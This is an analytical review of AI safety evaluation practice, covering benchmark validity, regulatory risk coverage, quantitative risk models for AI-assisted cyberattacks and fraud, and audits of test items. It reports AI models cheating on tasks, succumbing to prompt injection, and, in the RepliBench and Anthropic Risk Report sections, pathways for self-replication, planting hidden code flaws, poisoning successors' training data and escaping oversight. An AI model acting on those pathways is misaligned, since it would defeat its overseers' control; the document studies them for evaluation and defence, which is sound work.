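Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Item selection was also weak, as only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 12.3% used only readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger ones. A biology exam could similarly mislead evaluators if it left out the practical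 problems that stop people in a laboratory.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model passes 85 of 100 items and another passes 80. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.054

That is 5.4 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the models, so the second model could easily be just as good. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically through disclaimers, which readers can't use to judge whether a five-point gap is meaningful.

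Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard wasn't very high, since designers could meet it by suggesting that their test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About 31% compared their test with a more realistic setting, and 32% compared the models with people. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, but anyone who wants to use its score in a safety argument has to supply the evidence themselves.

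Some of these figures depend on difficult judgements. Two reviewers coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, this would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Counts of plain facts, such as whether a paper reports a statistical test, are probably more reliable than judgements about whether a definition is contested.

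### Matching test questions to the risks in EU rules

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether the tests cover the risks that regulators care about, which neither review did. They used the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Code sets out commitments for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a severe threat across the EU to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. By Prandi and colleagues' account, these commitments include identifying possible harms before and during development, assessing their likelihood and severity, putting safeguards in place, continuing to monitor the model after release, and reporting serious incidents.

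A pass-or-fail rate falls well short of this because it doesn't measure severity, and a failure rate on prompts chosen by a designer isn't the likelihood of harm in use. The Code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities for developers to evaluate. Its four main risks are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. But Prandi and colleagues say the Code doesn't explicitly map the capabilities and propensities to these risks, so someone else has to work out how they lead to them.

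Prandi and colleagues listed the benchmarks that five large developers had reported using. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. For a sample of 597 questions, experts labelled every capability and propensity on the Code's list that each question tested. Three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then judged which capabilities and propensities could combine to cause each of the four risks, and added up the labels.

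| Systemic risk | Matching labels | As a share of all questions | Labels for the dangerous capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 for manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN threats | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 for CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 for offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None for evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

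The last column is more informative than the percentages because it shows that nearly all the apparent coverage of manipulation comes from questions labelled as testing hallucination or social bias. Many of these belong to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Getting a historical date wrong has very little to do with persuading someone to hand over their savings. Similarly, 813 of the 844 labels for loss of control are for misalignment with human intentions, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of the questions with that label test knowledge of ethical theories. The percentages are also slightly misleading because a question can have several labels and be counted more than once.

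The study gives strong evidence that general benchmarks can't replace a risk assessment, but weaker evidence that nobody had tests for the missing risks. The collection contained no specialised test of biological or cyber capability. SecureBio's tests were on the original list of benchmarks in use, with OpenAI and Anthropic as users, but Prandi and colleagues didn't include them. They also left out coding benchmarks because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety. Yet the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that a developer used hard problems from one of these, SWE-bench Verified, to test whether a model could do AI research autonomously. Some of the zeros therefore result from which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose to include.

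The experts' sample is also too small to check rare labels well. Gemini found 17 CBRN questions in the whole collection. At that rate, the 597 questions in the sample would include about 0.05 of them on average, so good agreement on the sample is almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises a CBRN question. Prandi and colleagues reply that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to matter. This is probably true of the overall imbalance, but it would be unwise to rely on the figure of 17.

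### Whether other suites fill the gaps

Specialised public tests cover much of the missing biology and cybersecurity. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a project that tracks models on several of these tests, including Cybench, the set of security exercises that Open Philanthropy discussed, and BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find what is wrong with a laboratory protocol. Scale AI has added FORTRESS, a set of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. FORTRESS also tests whether safeguards stop a model from giving useful information.

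But a benchmark on a neglected topic may still not test the steps that matter. WMDP-Cyber, for example, measures knowledge about cyberattacks. It would fill a gap in Prandi and colleagues' table, but it would not show how its scores relate to successful attacks. New tests can also approach saturation quickly. In the monitoring project, the best score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0 within a year. The best score on CyberSecEval 2's test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7.

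*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes a more promising approach to misuse. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Evaluators can compare this cost with what different attackers could afford, which they can't do with a refusal rate. But the estimate covers only one step towards harm, since the model's help may not be good enough for an attack to succeed.

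Coverage of loss of control seems patchier. Developers can use RE-Bench, an open-source set of research engineering tasks, to study whether a model could automate AI research. Public indices also include tests of deception and cheating. Both tendencies are relevant, but a model that cheats on a coding task hasn't shown that it could escape human oversight or copy itself to another computer.

### Why evaluators choose the tests they do

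The reviews record what designers chose much more often than why, but their figures suggest that convenience matters. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, and 40.7% used only this method. Only 13% used human ratings. Exact matching takes little effort, and two laboratories will get the same score from the same answers, but it requires questions with one correct answer, which rules out questions such as whether a stranger would trust a chatbot. Scale AI is unusually open about this preference. It justifies FORTRESS partly by saying that existing benchmarks didn't test the relevant risks in a "scalable, objective manner".

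Reusing a test makes results easier to compare. All five developers in Prandi and colleagues' survey reported MMLU scores, but only two reported scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and only two on BBQ, which tests social bias. A new test, even a better one, has no earlier scores to compare with, which gives developers a reason to keep using the old one. The drawback is that old questions get into training data. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged using data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4.

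In tests of dangerous knowledge, a realistic question may also help an attacker. A detailed set of questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, would partly serve as instructions. Designers can ask about a safer related subject, which makes the question a more distant proxy, or keep the realistic questions secret. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. Scale AI has published 500 of the FORTRESS prompts and kept the rest out of the public dataset.

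The largest developers often start from a company policy when choosing tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, above which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. A company then needs tests to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

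Anthropic's biological tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in the November edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), show how this works. One of the company's thresholds concerned help for people with little expertise. To test for it, Anthropic used long virology tasks, questions about virology images, an exercise in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and part of the LAB-Bench set. The DNA exercise resembles a step an attacker might have to take, while the LAB-Bench questions are further from the harm because they test general laboratory skills. The policy-led approach can also leave gaps. Anthropic didn't test Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks, though a year later it tested Opus 5.5 for skills relevant to chemical weapons.

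A vague threshold gives a company a lot of freedom in choosing tests, because nobody can say in advance which score would cross it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Numerical thresholds would help only if someone could justify the numbers. For example, a company could require a model to score below 60% on a biology quiz without showing that models become dangerous at 60%.

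The law doesn't necessarily correct companies' choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation uses the companies' own policies as a source and point of reference. The paper therefore assesses those policies against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Without an outside standard, a weak habit that several companies share could come to look like accepted practice.

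### Company batteries and public indices

Two recent system cards and two public indices show how much a test suite depends on its purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the Risk Index, which ranks leading models on six tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, has since launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which, according to iAfrica, covers 17 benchmarks.

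| Battery | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 | Skills relevant to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research; responses to harmful requests; conduct as an agent | Judgements about thresholds, which affect the safeguards |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 | Among other things, biological capability, with separate groups of tests for "High" and "Critical" | Judgements about those levels |
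| Risk Index | Answers to risky virology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harm in text-based games | One average from 0 to 100, where lower is safer |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Cheating on tasks, prompt injection, manipulative design, excessive use of computing, ideological bias and other topics | Failure rates on each topic |

Anthropic and OpenAI give reasons in their system cards for some of the tests they chose. Both tie tests to thresholds, and OpenAI explains why it uses EUREKA-Bench as a proxy. The Center for AI Safety describes what each of its six tests measures and says it runs them all itself to make comparisons between models fair, but its announcement doesn't explain why it chose these six.

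There is also no explanation of why the Risk Index should count its tests equally. If a new model scored 12 points worse on the virology test and 12 points better on overconfidence in exam answers, its Risk Index would stay the same, though few people worried about biological weapons would consider that a fair trade. When the index launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6, and the Center called it the safest frontier model, but the scores show only that it did best on average across these particular tests.

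Gray Swan's results show large differences between current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models. These differences are useful to a business choosing a model. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter describes such a customer, a company that wants to host an open model itself and needs to know how it behaves by default. Some of the topics, such as excessive use of computing, are more relevant to that customer than to a government worried about catastrophe.

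Gray Swan presents the tracker as an independent alternative to developers' own results, but it has commercial ties to several of the companies it ranks. An article in the Bosnian edition of Forbes, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the laboratories Gray Swan serves, and reports that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The ties are a good reason to want someone else to repeat the rankings, though they don't show that the rankings are wrong.

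Public benchmarks are also only part of what laboratories run. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic had each run internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming, and whether a model obeys the right instructions when several conflict. A survey of published benchmarks would miss tests like these unless the companies described them. Prandi and colleagues accept that companies use confidential evaluations, but reply that these aren't part of any standard system of public accountability. That is a fair point, since outsiders can't rely on evidence that only the developer has seen. But counting public questions can't rule out that a developer has tested for evading oversight or self-replication and kept the results private.

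## Risk models that tie test items to steps towards harm

A review of test suites can identify risks that nobody tests for. But to find out whether the existing tests measure anything the harm depends on, someone has to start from the harm and work back to the test items. A *risk model* is a risk pathway with an estimate for each part. It follows events in the order they would happen, whereas a safety case follows the steps of an argument. Evaluators can use it to work out how much a better test score should change the expected harm.

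### How to build a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the research organisation SaferAI's method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They borrowed much of it from nuclear power and other industries where engineers estimate the risk of very rare accidents. The procedure below roughly follows theirs, using the earlier fraud example and invented numbers.

1. Choose a harm scenario by specifying the attacker, the target and the type of attack. Here, small-time fraudsters use a chatbot to cheat private individuals.
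2. Split the scenario into parts that someone could estimate: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss when it does. The chance of success splits further into writing the message, winning trust, obtaining payment and moving the money.
3. Estimate each part without AI. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 200 attempts a year, 0.9% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500. The yearly loss is 1,000 × 200 × 0.009 × $500 = $900,000.
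4. Find the step that now limits attackers, which here is winning trust, and pick or build a test item for it.
5. Ask experts how the estimates would change if a model could pass that item and attackers had full use of the model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them individually.
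6. Combine the revised estimates to get a range for the yearly loss.

Suppose two experts give these best guesses for a model that passes the trust test.

| | Without AI | Sceptical expert | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per fraudster per year | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| Chance of winning trust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.009 | 0.0108 | 0.027 |
| Yearly loss | $900,000 | $1.35 million | $5.4 million |

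The sceptical expert expects losses to rise by half and the worried one expects them to rise sixfold. Their answers to any single question differ by at most a factor of 2.5, but these differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together.

SaferAI combines such answers by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. This is repeated many times. Averaging the two experts' inputs first would give a loss of about $3.1 million, which neither believes, and would hide how much they disagree.

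Attackers sometimes have more than one way to succeed. If a fraudster can try two independent ways of obtaining payment, with chances of 0.4 and 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If he can try only one, his chance is 0.4 or 0.3, depending on which he chooses.

Splitting a pathway into smaller steps makes it easier to match each step with a test, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can make the estimates worse. For example, an expert who estimates how often fraudsters win people's trust can draw on everything they know about fraud, but if asked to estimate five separate conversational tricks, they may leave out a sixth that fraudsters also use.

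### Finding the step that holds attackers back

Testing every step would take a lot of effort, much of it on steps that attackers already find easy. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for the steps most worth testing. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided attacks into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. They then used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to identify the stages that took attackers the most time, effort and expertise. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the attack's total resources.

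Looking at an attacker's costs can reveal a limit that looking only at the probability of success would miss. AI may let attackers reach more targets without making any one attempt more likely to succeed, as with the fraudster who sends ten times as many messages. SaferAI's models can also include this effect, but they count it under the number of attempts.

For the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software flaws. These rates fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to 11 of 50. One more success would have doubled the rate for gathering information or for exploiting flaws, so the ranking of skills is quite uncertain.

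The scores are also too old to be strong evidence about current models. A more lasting result is that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked how attackers do reconnaissance, avoid detection and keep access to a system after breaking in. An evaluator who started from the available benchmarks might have missed this gap.

The framework is less complete in converting test scores into the time or expertise an attacker would save. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring these savings at each bottleneck, but the scores they report for Gemini are success rates. They use a heatmap to show where attacks might take less time or expertise. A 30% success rate on a set of challenges isn't enough to work out how many hours an attacker would save, so someone still has to judge that.

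### From a solved exercise to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts for a similar judgement about probabilities. They studied one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way in develops and installs malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

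The researchers selected five exercises from Cybench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest one its AI model could solve. Seven experts answered all the questions, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood them. The other five thought models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. For a model that could solve the hardest exercises, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%.

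The experts worked in two groups, which came to disagree. These estimates were for the second-hardest exercise, which took the fastest team about four hours.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. One member of Group A went from 40% to 55%, so part of the final disagreement may depend on who happened to be in which group.

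Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and that a model able to solve such hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were too self-contained, because real malware has to handle many connected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well. In effect, Group A expected this model to multiply the step's chance of success by 2.3, and Group B by 1.3.

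The dispute is about what Cybench measures, so more Cybench scores couldn't resolve it. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the *inference gap*. They suggest narrowing it with tests closer to the real task, such as studies of how much AI helps people do that task.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

A larger SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to whole attacks. Its nine risk models cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The steps in the models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do.

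They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI model did the scoring. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. They then matched each uncertain part of an attack with one of these two benchmarks.

Asking people for all the estimates would have taken too long. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts and produce the estimates. A real expert then checked the results for implausible values.

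Both human experts and Claude made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times what Claude estimated. If the same bias affects the other scenarios, their totals are too low.

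The human estimates also had problems. The correlation between an answer's distance from everyone else's and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, although outlying answers might be expected to have wider ranges. One expert gave the same estimate for every exercise, however hard. Another seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither the least skilled nor the most skilled attackers consistently gained more. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly increased their success rate or the damage they did.

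The estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanations Claude gave with its estimates partly support this, because they said that unreliable AI tools could slow skilled attackers down. But there was also a statistical reason. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the researchers used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

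Suppose the baseline estimate puts the most likely loss at $20 million, with a range of $10 million to $150 million and a mean of $40 million. If the estimate with AI puts the most likely loss at $22 million, with a range of $15 million to $30 million, the mean is about $22 million. The most likely loss has gone up, but the mean has almost halved because the range no longer includes very large losses. Murray and colleagues report that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so these two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

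Phishing had the largest increase with the AI of the time, but neither benchmark tests phishing. In its explanations, Claude referred to things AI models could already do, such as writing personalised emails and collecting information about victims. For phishing, the benchmark score is only a rough sign of general ability, the kind of common-cause proxy that a risk model should help evaluators avoid. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark for social engineering and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

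### How much of an attack a test reproduces

Cybersecurity tests differ a lot in how much of an attack they include. Quizzes are the easiest to run. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists one with more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions covering nine domains. Isolated challenges, such as those in Cybench, usually require the model to break into only one target. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out many connected steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built one in which the model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network.

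| Test | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | None of the attack, only knowledge that may help with it | Carrying out any step |
| Isolated challenge | One step, or a few closely related ones | Finding the target and linking steps across a network |
| AISI's 32-step range | A long attack, from exploring the network to taking it over | Active defenders, and any penalty for setting off alarms |

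Linking the steps matters because small failure rates compound. If a model succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time, it completes the whole attack only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. A set of isolated challenges would show an improvement of only four percentage points, though the model had become almost four times as likely to finish the attack. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often retry a failed one, so a range can measure a model's chance of finishing an attack when evaluators couldn't reliably calculate it from separate scores.

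The number of steps completed can also be a misleading measure of progress. A model that completes 16 of the 32 steps isn't necessarily halfway to taking over the network, because the remaining steps may include the one where most attackers fail.

A model that takes over AISI's network, which has no defenders, has shown that it can attack a poorly defended company, but a security team might have noticed it at the third step. Failure without defenders is better evidence that a model couldn't attack a well-defended company, as long as the evaluators gave it good tools and enough time. The range also has to include at least one route that works, which a real network may not have. The test doesn't measure how many people would attempt such an attack or how much damage they would do, so its result still has to go into a larger risk model.

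### When the AI system is the attacker

If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no human attacker for it to help. Murray and colleagues note that a baseline without AI therefore doesn't apply in the same way. Evaluators can still divide the pathway to harm into steps and ask whether the system could manage each one.

AISI did this for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the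 tasks, it did so in 9 groups. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, for example, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies.

Allowing ten attempts is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model needs only a 7% chance on each one to have an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). A 7% success rate might be enough for a task the model can repeat unnoticed, such as filling in a form, but it is much less worrying if the first failure would alert someone. The separate tasks do help to identify what limits the model. For example, a model that can't pass identity checks can't rent computers from providers that require them, though it might steal access or persuade a person to help.

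Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the company's activities as a whole. It covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new weapons of these types. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how large it thinks the remaining risk is.

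The sabotage section considers eight pathways separately. In one, a model plants hidden flaws in code to help later models. In others, it corrupts the data used to train its successors or copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. Some of these pathways depend on access and oversight as much as on ability, and a test of the model can't measure how closely its owner will supervise it. Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

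Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. These labels make it hard to tell whether one risk is twice as large as the other or a hundred times. But Anthropic separates the threats and pathways, which makes it easier for outsiders to see which evidence is supposed to support which conclusion.

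### Weighting failures by exposure

A full risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Yu and colleagues suggest a much simpler conversion for refusal tests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages to chatbots that make a certain kind of request. If a model fails to refuse 10% of such requests, and they make up 1% of messages, then about one message in a thousand gets an answer it shouldn't. Yu and colleagues illustrate this calculation with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and prevalences from a collection of real conversations. Two of their results don't follow from the calculation.

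| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Result of the formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.0079 | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 0.0593 | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

Swapping the prevalences of violence and sexual content in the formula gives the published results for both. Either the table lists the prevalences in the wrong rows or the researchers mixed them up in the calculation. If the prevalences in the table are correct, exposure is about six times higher for sexual content than for violence, but the published results show much higher exposure for violence.

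The mistake doesn't change the general point that a refusal rate alone is a poor guide to how often users receive harmful answers. The model's failure rate is about nine times higher for violence than for self-harm, but exposure varies about 800-fold across the four categories.

Exposure still isn't harm, because a model might answer a violent request with information the user could have found in any library. Weighting by prevalence also suits common harms better than rare, catastrophic ones. Requests for help with biological weapons might be a tiny share of all messages, but one determined person can keep rephrasing a request until the model answers.

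In an example about copyright, Yu and colleagues estimate harm by adding further factors to a benchmark failure rate. On the benchmark, 0.6% of attempts to extract copyrighted text from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded. They multiply this by the share of messages that attempt any kind of jailbreak (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million messages a year and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten. The calculation treats every jailbreak attempt as an attempt to extract copyrighted text. If only a tenth were, the expected cost would fall to about $1,400.

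Researchers have also estimated how much harm chatbots might do when American teenagers ask for help with their mental health. They wrote conversations about problems such as suicide attempts, graded the chatbots' responses, and combined the grades with estimates of how serious each situation was and how many teenagers used each chatbot.

| Model | Responses below "Good" | Platform share | Monthly interactions | Estimated burden |
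|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.5% | 59% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.7% | 10% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 3% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

These figures are for suicide attempts that resulted in injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell short equally often, but Yu and colleagues estimate that the burden from GPT was about 14 times as large. GPT's platform share was almost 20 times Claude's, which more than explains the difference. Claude's burden per interaction was higher, at about 0.52 compared with 0.34 for GPT. A regulator might reasonably examine GPT first, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would care more about the quality of each response.

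The estimates are rough. The researchers' formula assumes that usage is proportional to share, so Gemini, with a 10% share, should have had about 7,800 interactions, not 14,000. An AI model graded the responses and matched an expert's grade exactly on only 77% of 30 sampled items. Some mismatches may not have moved a response across the "Good" threshold, but they make a difference of a few percentage points between models hard to trust. Yu and colleagues present the burden as a way to set priorities, not as a count of injured teenagers.

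### Whether guessed numbers are better than none

Most inputs to these models are guesses, and even the baselines are uncertain because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep successful attacks quiet. SaferAI tested one of its reviewers by changing three of the twelve probabilities he was about to check, and Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three. This is some evidence that an expert can recognise a bad baseline, but it doesn't show that he could predict what criminals would do with an AI model that nobody has built yet.

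The main reply is that decisions made without numbers also rest on guesses. A company that releases a model because it did badly on Cybench is assuming something about how Cybench scores relate to real attacks. Once experts write their assumptions down as numbers, others can see which ones matter. In the fraud example, the worried expert's estimate of the loss was four times the sceptical expert's. The trust estimates contributed a factor of 2.5 and the number of attempts a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, which Murray and colleagues use to divide an increase among its causes, trust accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement. A study of whether chatbots can win people's trust would therefore be more useful than another writing test.

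Numbers also make it easier to discover that a risk model is wrong. If the model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't change, something in the model needs fixing. The comparison is difficult because AI models, criminals and defenders all change at the same time. SaferAI hopes to get a cleaner test by publishing predictions before studies of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks.

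A harder problem is that a risk model includes only the pathways its developers thought of. SaferAI's researchers selected nine scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack, partly by looking at which attacks had been common. Murray and colleagues accept that this favours familiar attacks but think new kinds will be a fairly small part of the risk over the next year. They also assume, for simplicity, that an attack can't succeed by a route missing from the model. Leaving out a route can matter more than any refinement of the known steps. If the modelled fraud succeeds 0.9% of the time and an overlooked route has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.9%, more than twice the estimate. Open-ended testing is still necessary to find such routes.

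The results can also look more precise than they are. The ranges reflect how unsure the experts were about their answers, but not whether the model has the right steps. SaferAI doesn't model the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers, and its ranges probably understate very large, rare losses. The ranges also don't account for the possibility that evaluators failed to get the best performance out of an AI system. Murray and colleagues expect that this would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if it were included, because it would affect all the risk models at once.

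Comparing losses with and without AI is more reliable than estimating total losses. If there are 10,000 fraudsters rather than 1,000, the yearly loss without AI is $9 million rather than $900,000, but the worried expert still expects AI to raise it sixfold. Errors in anything that AI leaves unchanged cancel out of the comparison, but errors about AI's effects remain, and Groups A and B could not agree on those effects even for a single step.

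## Audits of individual test items

SaferAI's experts disagreed about what solving a Cybench exercise would mean for criminals, but they assumed that a model credited with solving an exercise had really solved it. People who check tests item by item have often found otherwise. Some scorers reject correct answers and others give marks to agents that did nothing, and neither fault is visible in the total score.

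An auditor can begin by asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recalls these two questions from discussing biology papers as a graduate student. For a single test item, they expand into seven steps.

1. State the claim that people use the item to support.
2. Find the step of the risk pathway that the item bears on, and how it bears on it.
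3. Work out how a model could pass without the attribute, or fail with it.
4. Check the answer key and the scorer.
5. Run trivial baselines, meaning programs that plainly lack the attribute.
6. Read the logs of both passes and failures.
7. Have someone with relevant expertise attempt the item.

The first three steps need only thought, so an auditor can discard a hopeless item before paying for anything.

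The first of two invented examples is a refusal item. A user asks the model for a week of affectionate messages to send to a recently widowed woman, so that she will trust him enough to lend him money. The model passes if it refuses, and another language model decides whether it did.

The second item is an agent task in the style of τ-Bench Airline, a public set of 50 tasks from the company Sierra. The agent serves a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. In our task, a customer with a non-refundable ticket keeps demanding a refund. The agent passes if the booking record is unchanged at the end.

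### The claim and its place on the pathway

The refusal item directly supports only the claim that the model declines this request when it is worded this way. Someone who cites the item in a safety argument probably wants to support a broader claim, such as that the model gives romance fraudsters little help. Similarly, the agent task shows only that the agent left one booking alone, but an airline would like to know whether it can trust the agent with refunds.

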